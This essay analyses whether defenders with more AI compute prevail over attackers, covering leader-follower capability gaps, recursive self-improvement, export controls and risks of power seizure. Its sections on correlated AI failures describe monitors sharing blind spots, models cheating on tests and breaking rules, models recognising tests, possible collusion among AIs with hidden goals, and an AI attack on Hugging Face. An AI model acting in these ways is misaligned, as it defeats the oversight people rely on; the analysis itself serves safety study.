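| 99 times | 0.37 | 31% |

A defender with 99 times the attacker's compute can still lose almost a third of the time, because the attacker needs only one flaw. But this risk goes away if both sides keep adding compute. In the middle row, if both use ten times as much, the expected number of usable flaws falls from 3.5 to less than 0.01.

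This model of software is optimistic in assuming that users install every fix immediately and that programmers add no new flaws. Biology may lack the favourable end of the curve, because nobody can correct a flaw in the human immune system at short notice, as a programmer can in software.

The answer also depends on what counts as prevailing. Barak suggested in the comments that killing 99% of people might be ten times as hard as killing 90%, which supports the claim in the title of his sixth thesis that humanity can survive. He agreed that an attack that kills 90% isn't reassuring. A defence could therefore ensure that humanity survives and still fail by most people's standards.

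### Defenders have to work through institutions

An attacker can act as soon as it has a working attack, while defenders often need a budget, an approval or a law first. Suppose engineers need 10 days to write and test a fix, and a hospital needs another 20 to approve and install it. Ten times the compute might cut the 10 days to one, but the hospital would still be exposed for 21 days instead of 30. If attackers can turn the published fix into a working attack within a day, they have at least 19 days to use it before the hospital installs the fix, and the defenders' extra compute doesn't shorten that period.

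Barak replies that AI can also shorten the slow part. Hospitals and city governments often can't pay for full-time security staff, and he expects AI agents to install their patches and watch their networks around the clock. That seems right for routine work, but it is harder to see how compute would speed up a procurement committee or a regulator who has to approve new software in a medical device. Barak accepts that attackers may adopt AI earlier, and thinks governments and AI companies should help defenders first.

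Governments can also act quickly when they are frightened enough. Barak takes the stay-at-home orders during the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that governments would take radical steps against an engineered virus. But the pandemic is mixed evidence, because the world spent vastly more on its response than a laboratory would need to make a similar virus, and people who resented the restrictions may be slower to accept them next time.

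Barak observes that in the United States the legislature and the courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive. If the threat came from inside the government, such as a president using AI to rule unlawfully, the defenders would be the branches with the least AI, however much compute the country had.

### Most compute is busy with other work

Chips used to recommend videos don't contribute to defense. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and serving customers. Most of that work was probably neutral in Barak's terms, and so is most of the work done on the rest of the world's chips.

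Suppose defenders have 99% of all compute and use 1% of it for defence, while attackers have the remaining 1% and use all of it for attack. The defenders are then using 0.99% of all compute against the attackers' 1%, despite owning 99 times as much. To use 100 times as much as the attackers, the defenders would need slightly more compute than they have.

The fixed share of compute that Barak's defenders must set aside for safety depends on the attacker. With 1% of its compute, OpenAI would have 17 times as much as a criminal group with 1,000 H100s, and a few companies that set aside the same share could together have 50 times as much. Against a state with a million H100s, 1% from every owner in the world would not be enough.

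Owners could also move chips from advertising to defence once an attack begins. This would help in a long campaign, when defenders have months to search for flaws and rebuild damaged systems, but it wouldn't help much against an attack that ends within a day or goes unnoticed until it has succeeded.

### Similar AIs may fail together

Barak counts compute on its owner's side, which assumes that the AI running on it does what the owner wants. But when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the attack ran for a while on chips that anyone would have counted as neutral or defensive.

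One such failure matters less if the world's other AIs keep working properly, but many of them may be copies of the same model. Suppose defenders have 99 units of compute and attackers have 1, and three models each run on a third of the defenders' compute. If one of the three turns against its users everywhere at once, the attackers' side has 34 units and the defenders have 66, so the defenders' advantage falls from 99:1 to about 2:1. If one model runs on more than half of the defenders' compute, its failure leaves them with less compute than the attackers.

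Copies of the same AI can fail together even if they don't cooperate. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, both miss the same action only 0.25% of the time. If both run the same model and have exactly the same blind spots, they miss it 5% of the time, and adding a thousand more copies wouldn't help. A jailbreak that works on one copy will probably work on the others too. Barak hopes that defenders can protect many different systems by securing one common layer of AI. That would spread fixes faster but also give attackers a single target.

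This objection is a particular problem for Barak's argument, which also depends on models being of similar quality. Developers end up with comparable models partly because they read the same papers, train on similar text and sometimes distil one another's models. Each of these practices could also give the models similar weaknesses. Equally capable models could still have quite different faults, but the usual ways of catching up don't make that likely.

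Barak's reply depends on "bounded misalignment", the idea that current models' failures are related to the task they were given. These models misunderstand instructions, cheat on tests and break obvious rules to finish a task, but they don't appear to pretend to do one job while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If so, a model told to attack a problem and another told to watch it would have no shared goal to collude over, even if they were copies. Defenders could detect more failures by adding monitors and varying their instructions, and a monitor could safely be stronger than the model it watches. This matters a good deal to Barak, because *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* argues that detection is more important than prevention.

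He admits that secret, long-term goals could appear in more capable models, and that tests for them will get harder to trust as models learn to recognise when someone is testing them. If such goals did appear, having many powerful AIs would offer little protection, since AIs that preferred one another's goals to ours could work together. Using monitors from several developers would reduce the risk of shared blind spots, but wouldn't remove the weaknesses that all current models share.

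### An attacker with 1% of the compute

If power is proportional to effective compute, an attacker with 1% of the defender's compute needs methods that are 100 times as efficient to match the defender.

If efficiency grows by a factor of r each year, a lead of t years makes the attacker r^t times as efficient. The estimates of r range widely, so the table uses 3, 6 and 60:

| Growth in efficiency per year | Gain from a six-month lead | Defender's remaining advantage |
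|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 58 to 1 |
| 6 times | 2.4 times | 41 to 1 |
| 60 times | 7.7 times | 13 to 1 |

Even at the highest rate, a six-month lead isn't nearly enough for the attacker, who would need more than a year. The table probably overstates the attacker's chances, since the highest rate is for catching up with existing models, not for moving ahead of them. Attackers who depend on open weights are also usually behind the best closed models. If the defender has the six-month lead, its 100-to-1 advantage grows to between 173 to 1 and 775 to 1.

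An attacker with a lead would most likely come from inside a leading developer, and could be the management, a group of employees or the company's own AI. Such an attacker might control far more than 1% of the world's compute. If it had OpenAI's share, an estimated 11% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, it would need to be only about eight times as efficient as the rest of the world to match it. A six-month lead at the highest rate would almost achieve this, making the attacker 7.7 times as efficient. At the lowest rate, the rest of the world would still be ahead by nearly 5 to 1.

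This calculation assumes that the defender can make up for a weaker model by running it more. That assumption fails when the outcome depends on a step that only the better model can take. Suppose the attacker's model finds a certain flaw in 1% of attempts, and the defender's model never does. With 300 attempts, the attacker has a 95% chance of finding the flaw. The defender could make 30,000 attempts without finding it, and so wouldn't know to fix it. Its hundredfold advantage in compute doesn't help with this task, and the attacker's lead is decisive even if it lasts only a few weeks.

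The calculation can also fail when the defender has the better model. Suppose any model above a certain capability can design a dangerous virus, and defenders reach that level six months before the attackers. They use that time to design a vaccine and start building factories to make it, but the factories take nine months to build. The attackers are ready three months before the defence is, and the defenders' extra compute doesn't help unless it speeds up construction.

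Total compute is a particularly poor guide when many groups cross the threshold. If 1,000 groups each have a 0.1% chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack in a given year, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one attack is 63%, even though the groups together might own less compute than one cloud company. Barak's comparison with North Korea works best for a single opponent that other states can watch and deter, and is much less reassuring when there are a thousand unidentified opponents.

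Some thresholds favour defenders. If defenders prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, and the proof's assumptions are correct, no amount of compute will help an attacker find such a flaw. The attacker would need another method, such as persuading an employee to give up a password.

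## Whether the gap between leaders and followers will close

In 2026 the best open-weight models were a few months behind the best closed ones. The richest developers might extend their lead because they can increase their compute faster than anyone else. But each tenfold increase in compute reduces a model's loss by less than the one before, which gives followers a chance to catch up.

### The case for convergence

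*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a leader that raises its training budget 3.57-fold each year with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every model. Both benefit from better chips, which give 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and from better methods, which multiply effective compute by 2.8 each year. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year, and the leader's about 14-fold.

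If both losses follow the Chinchilla formula, the gap after t years is

gap = 1070 × (3.9^t × C_0)^−0.155 − 1070 × (14^t × C_0)^−0.155

where C_0 is the 10^20 FLOP that each developer starts with. The gap begins at zero, peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, and falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. It closes because no model can get below the irreducible loss. The leader soon has little left to gain, while the follower continues to improve.

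The timing of the peak is uncertain. Under the older scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues, it comes after about ten years instead of three. The leader couldn't keep up this growth in spending for twenty years, because a single model would then cost over $100 trillion, roughly the annual output of the world economy.

People who only want to run a model should catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of given quality falls ninefold a year. When running costs fall tenfold, a user can afford a model ten times as large, and a well-trained model of that size takes about 100 times the training compute. But the user still needs someone to release the weights or sell access.

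The paper's data give mixed support to its argument that the gap will close. The gap on MMLU-Pro between the best model overall and the best one costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens narrowed quickly, but in a comparison by number of parameters, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow. The paper also warns that its argument may not hold for models that learn from reinforcement learning or their own data, since these can go beyond predicting human text. It may also not hold in direct competition, where a tiny difference in loss could decide who wins.

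### Meek and mighty measures

Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three authors of the original argument, later showed that the conclusion depends on how we measure capability. Let P(C) be a model's performance after training with effective compute C. They require only that P changes smoothly and never falls as C grows. Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor of b each year and the follower's by a smaller factor a, both greater than 1. The measure is "meek" if the gap always disappears in the end, whatever the growth rates and the starting compute:

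P(b^t × C_0) − P(a^t × C_0) → 0 as t → ∞

Otherwise the measure is "mighty". A gap on a mighty measure may grow forever, but it can also settle at a constant size.

On any measure with an upper limit, the gap between leader and follower eventually shrinks. Performance never falls, so the leader gets to the limit first while the follower's score keeps rising towards it.

A measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. In symbols, the condition is

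P(C)/log log C → 0 as C → ∞

This theorem also assumes that the measure doesn't keep speeding up and slowing down relative to log log C. The double logarithm is the boundary because the logarithms of the leader's and follower's compute are t log b + log C_0 and t log a + log C_0, and their ratio approaches log b/log a over time. Taking logarithms again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference. If the leader's compute grows 10-fold a year and the follower's 3-fold, the gap in a measure equal to log log C approaches ln(ln 10/ln 3), or about 0.74, and never closes.

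Very few useful measures grow as slowly as log log C. With natural logarithms, it rises by only 0.69 when compute goes from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP. The ECI rises faster, with the logarithm of compute, so it is mighty. If it rose 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the gap between these two developers would grow by about 5 points every year.

Fogelson and colleagues also prove that a measure keeps its classification as meek or mighty if compute grows as a power of time (t^b for one side and t^a for the other) instead of exponentially. The gap on meek measures then closes more slowly.

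For a worked example, take the slope of 0.79 in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute that Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro. Both developers start at 50%. The leader's log-odds are 0.79t after t years, and the follower's are 0.79 × log10(3) × t, or about 0.38t. Suppose both also start with a time horizon of one hour, and that it grows as C^0.6, the rough estimate from the Llama models:

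| Years | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap | Follower's errors per leader's error | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 1 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 2 | 83% | 68% | 15 points | 1.9 | 16 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 5 | 98% | 87% | 11 points | 7 | 1,000 hours | 27 hours |
| 10 | 99.96% | 97.7% | 2 points | 61 | 1 million hours | 729 hours |

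After ten years, the two models score almost the same on the exam, though the follower's makes 61 times as many mistakes. The follower's model can do only about four months of skilled full-time work on its own, while the leader's can do about 500 years' worth. Nobody knows whether either trend would hold that long.

The lag in months can also grow while the score gap closes. This follower takes about 2.1 times as long as the leader to reach any given level, so it needs 10.5 years to match what the leader achieved in five. Fogelson and colleagues calculate from historical growth rates that a developer with a fixed budget advances at about 55% of the leader's speed, but real followers such as Moonshot also raise their budgets. If a follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's and it learns new methods as quickly, the lag stays the same.

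Which measure matters depends on what people want to do. Chess programs can keep getting stronger, but any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so people need a better program to win a tournament against other programs but not to beat human players. Similarly, models good enough to reproduce a known software flaw will spread, but an attacker trying to get past a defender who keeps improving may never catch up.

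### Cheaper training helps leaders too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model to a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that all developers, including those already ahead, can get a better model for the same money.

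In one example, a large developer, a smaller company and an individual each spend a constant amount on compute and learn every new method at the same time. The large developer is the first to train a model with some new ability, followed by the smaller company and eventually the individual. By then the large developer has a much better model. Dangerous abilities can therefore spread widely even if the same companies always stay ahead.

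This order gives the large developer time to build defences before the ability spreads. That time may help little in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

Leaders lose their advantage in performance when further improvement stops being useful. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model hardly helps. Even then, a large developer may keep its customers because its model is built into products they already use, and it can still run more copies than anyone else.

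When Pilz and colleagues drop the assumption of constant spending, the leaders move further ahead because they have raised their budgets much faster than others. They also note growing secrecy. OpenAI, for example, explained how it made GPT-2 but not GPT-4. Secrecy slows followers down, but Fogelson and colleagues find that on measures that have an upper limit, followers still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops completely.

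### AI that speeds up AI research

A leader could stay ahead for much longer if its models help it build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from using chatbots for snippets of code to using agents that sometimes write entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding tool Claude Code, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. At OpenAI, daily spending on coding agents for the median researcher rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart reproduced in Willison (2026).

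Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Writing code is only part of research. If it took 40% of a project's time and became eight times as fast, while the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only about 1.5 times as fast. Agents may also do the easy work first. After several researchers observed that AI was picking only the low-hanging fruit, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compared agents to a robot that helps pick apples.

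Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI would keep accelerating it without any growth in human staff or compute. Better methods lead to better models, which make research more effective, which leads to better methods. The strength of this loop is the product of three numbers:

1. The return to research, or the percentage by which methods eventually improve for each 1% of extra research effort. They estimate it at 1, because both methods and research effort have been improving or growing about threefold a year.
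2. The increase in research productivity from one extra point on the ECI. Their rough estimate is 9% since the launch of coding agents.
3. The effect of better methods on the ECI. A 1% improvement in methods adds about 0.065 points, which enters the formula as 6.5.

With these estimates,

loop strength = 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

Progress becomes self-sustaining only above 1, which would require each ECI point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. At 0.6, an extra 1% of research effort leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, so the acceleration dies out, with AI having raised the total gain from 1% to about 2.5%.

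The result is sensitive to the inputs. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. The calculation also assumes a gain of about 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute. The Llama models gained about 10, and using that figure instead raises the threshold to about 23%.

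The 9% is the least reliable number because it depends on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey and roughly 4 times in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. They think the loop is getting stronger. Two of them wrote in a METR (2026) research note that they found no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks and couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

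The most disputed bottleneck is compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. A thousand AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips if every idea needs a large experiment, but the shortage matters less if they can choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. Barnett's finding that researchers could have made many innovations with little hardware supports the second possibility, though a developer still has to confirm that a method works at large scale. An attempt to measure how well research labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive.

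Some parts of the work also have a limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, better programming can at most double the program's speed. AI could therefore cause a burst of progress on the parts it is good at, followed by a slowdown when the remaining parts limit the pace. Cunningham and colleagues think progress may also be narrow, with AI becoming much better at optimising algorithms but not at most other valuable work.

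Even a modest speed-up could widen the gap if only the leader gets it. If a follower is six months behind and the frontier rises by 15 ECI points a year, the gap is 7.5 points. If the leader's pace then doubles for a year and the follower's doesn't, the gap grows to 22.5 points, or eighteen months of progress at the old rate.

However, the leader would have to keep its automated researchers to itself. Followers can use them too once the model is on sale, and an open-weight model of similar quality may arrive a few months later. Followers would still have fewer chips to run them on. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that automation will expand the effective workforce of each leading American developer from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Only a company with a great deal of inference compute could run that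 many.

### Restrictions on followers

Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for Chinese companies to rent large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Renting had let these companies use Nvidia chips without importing them. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot relies heavily on such rentals and expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. An anonymous source thinks Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027.

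A developer's lag behind the frontier grows until its next release, so releasing less often increases its average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as before. If a developer's models are two months behind when they come out, the average lag is five months with a release every six months and eight months with a release every twelve.

Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. The Business Times reports that better defences against distillation helped delay it, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. In the meantime Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs like models three or four times as large. If that is true, the shortage of compute has pushed Zhipu towards more efficient methods. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation and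 attributes it to its own architectural changes.

Distillation is only one way Chinese developers benefit from being behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls the whole advantage "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to reduce wind resistance. Chinese developers can also copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, buy the same training tasks more cheaply, or steal secrets. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States at all. Blocking distillation alone would presumably set China back by less than seven months.

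Export controls could have a lasting effect on measures such as the time horizon, where a difference in compute growth produces a growing gap. If a dangerous ability requires only a fixed level on such a measure, Fogelson and colleagues expect the controls to only delay the restricted country in reaching it, as long as that country's chips and methods keep improving.

Developers of open models could also widen the gap for everyone else by restricting access to them. Moonshot imposed stricter licence terms on Kimi K3 than on K2. Meta released its Llama models openly but kept Muse Spark closed, and Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 only as a service. RedMonk found, according to @IT, that developers were taking longer to release weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons. However, OpenAI released gpt-oss openly, and 51% of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks are still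 open in some form.

If Moonshot stopped releasing weights, its own models would be as good as before, but hospitals and criminals would both have to use another developer's. In December 2026, the best American open model was about twice as far behind the frontier as the best Chinese one. If every Chinese developer closed its future models, the lag of open models might therefore double, even if Chinese companies were as capable as before. The effect would be gradual because existing weights would remain public.

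### If the leaders slow down

Leaders may choose to give up some of their advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei argues that democratic countries should slow AI development, but only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer about how large that lead would have to be. She argues that no lead will feel large enough, because the fear of losing to China makes people believe selective evidence that China is catching up.

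If the leaders paused, followers wouldn't necessarily keep progressing at their usual speed. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind, and American companies stop for six months. If Chinese progress continues as before, the gap shrinks to one month. If half of that progress depended on following American companies, and there is nothing new to follow, the gap shrinks only to four months. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that we need to know how much of China's capability is homegrown before we can predict what a slowdown would do.

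According to ChinaTalk, if American companies' compute or their use of AI for research were limited, the United States would lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it. Diminishing returns to compute reduce the loss. At 10 ECI points per tenfold increase, a developer that halves its training compute loses about 3 points, or two to three months of progress. Giving up automated research could set a developer back much further if the loop described above becomes stronger.

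American companies could instead keep developing at full speed but test each model for longer before release. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese developers would learn from models that were six months older. ChinaTalk concludes that this would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. Public rankings would show a smaller gap, because the American models on sale would be older.

This kind of delay would put the developers' own staff further ahead of everyone else. Hospitals and security companies can use only the models released to them, so they would lose some of their advantage over attackers who use open-weight models. Giving selected defenders early access would solve part of this problem.

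### Limits on compute and support for followers

The largest developers can't keep multiplying their compute indefinitely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the biggest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they hit limits such as electricity supply. At the historical rate of 4.5-fold a year, that would take about six years. The money may run out earlier. Fogelson and colleagues point out that developers need enough revenue to justify their growing budgets, and that the compute gap might shrink if revenue stops keeping up.

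If a leader's compute stopped growing while a follower with 1% as much kept tripling its own every year, the follower would catch up in about 4.2 years. This assumes that the limits that stopped the leader would not stop the follower before it caught up. Mertens and colleagues also expect frontier progress to slow significantly if compute growth does, since better methods would have to provide more of the improvement.

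Chinese developers need domestic chips to keep growing under export controls. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200. The Nvidia chip can perform 50 quadrillion operations a second for inference, against 2 quadrillion for Huawei's at 4-bit precision. It also moves data to and from memory about five times as fast. To match one Nvidia chip, China would have to manufacture, power and connect around 25 Huawei chips when arithmetic speed is the limit, but only about five when memory speed is.

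State money could pay for some of this. @IT reports that China supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu through measures including a fund of about $8 billion. OpenAI alone probably spent more than that on research compute in 2025. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, so whether they can afford to keep giving their models away may depend on government support.

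### The forecast of a nine-month gap

In July 2026, soon after the release of Kimi K3, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) said China's advances were putting pressure on its American rivals. By late November, Tom's Hardware was warning that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

The forecast has little support. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware then says the gap would grow to an estimated nine months if defences against distillation slowed Chinese developers further, but it gives no calculation for the extra months. It also treats the open-weight gap and the gap between China and the United States as the same.

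As evidence, the article cites the six-to-seven-month lag in hacking that Epoch AI reports for GLM-5.3. It also cites the Intelligence Index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65. Tom's Hardware acknowledges that part of the wider gap there comes from the index's new tests.

A nine-month lag is still plausible. 80,000 Hours puts the current lag at about six and a half months across dozens of tests, and quotes David Sacks saying the United States is only six to nine months ahead. If ChinaTalk's estimates are right, Chinese developers would fall nine months behind if they lost about a third of the benefit they get from following American companies. Nobody has measured how much of that benefit the new restrictions remove.

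Release dates alone could also produce a nine-month lag on the Progress Index. This would happen if no Chinese model better than Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared before June 2027, even if Moonshot had a much stronger model almost ready. An earlier release of GLM-5.5 could prevent this.

The gap in compute suggests a similar range. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI compute. If American developers also used 16 times as much to train each model, the Llama slope would predict a gap of 12 ECI points, or about ten months. Counting the chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent abroad reduces the difference in compute, and a sixfold difference would predict a gap of six or seven months. These are only rough checks, because we can't tell from a country's total compute how much its best developer uses to train one model.

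### Exclusive access and the seizure of power

A lead of a few months might become much more valuable if AI takes over research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the number of AI workers that developers could run grows about 25-fold a year, with a factor of 2.5 from inference compute and 10 from greater efficiency. Once AI does about as much research as people do, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has, and a century of technological progress might take less than ten years. The paper lists a takeover by the people who control superintelligence among the main dangers of rapid progress.

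A group that is six months ahead has about 2% more research effort than its rivals if that effort grows at the human rate, and five times as much if it grows 25-fold a year. With a fivefold lead, the group might develop new weapons before anyone else understood what was happening, while courts and legislatures continued to work at their usual speed. Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to help. A group with enough obedient AI workers would need fewer people to cooperate.

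Forethought therefore recommends keeping data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and between countries. Gundlach and colleagues see a similar danger in the years when, in their convergence model, a few developers are far ahead. Governments would have time to regulate those developers, but the developers would also have time to accumulate power. If they did, closing the gap on bounded measures ten years later would not help much.

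Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have released models of nearly equal capability. If one company tried to seize power, the others would have comparable systems to help stop it, unless that company secretly had a much better internal model. A government that took control of all three companies would face no comparable American rival.

A group's power also depends on more than its research effort. A group with five times as many AI researchers can't build five times as many drones in six months if it needs new factories first. Forethought accepts that progress would be slower in fields with expensive or slow experiments. This objection is weaker for cyberattacks and persuasion, where the group might need little beyond its existing computers.

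Spreading access is also risky, because if everyone can use the strongest models, so can people who want to make biological weapons. As a middle option between a single owner and public weights, governments could require developers to give courts, legislatures, security agencies and rival companies access through a monitored service. These institutions would need a guarantee that neither the developer nor the executive branch could switch off the service in a dispute. Users of Claude Fable 5 had no such guarantee during the June suspension.
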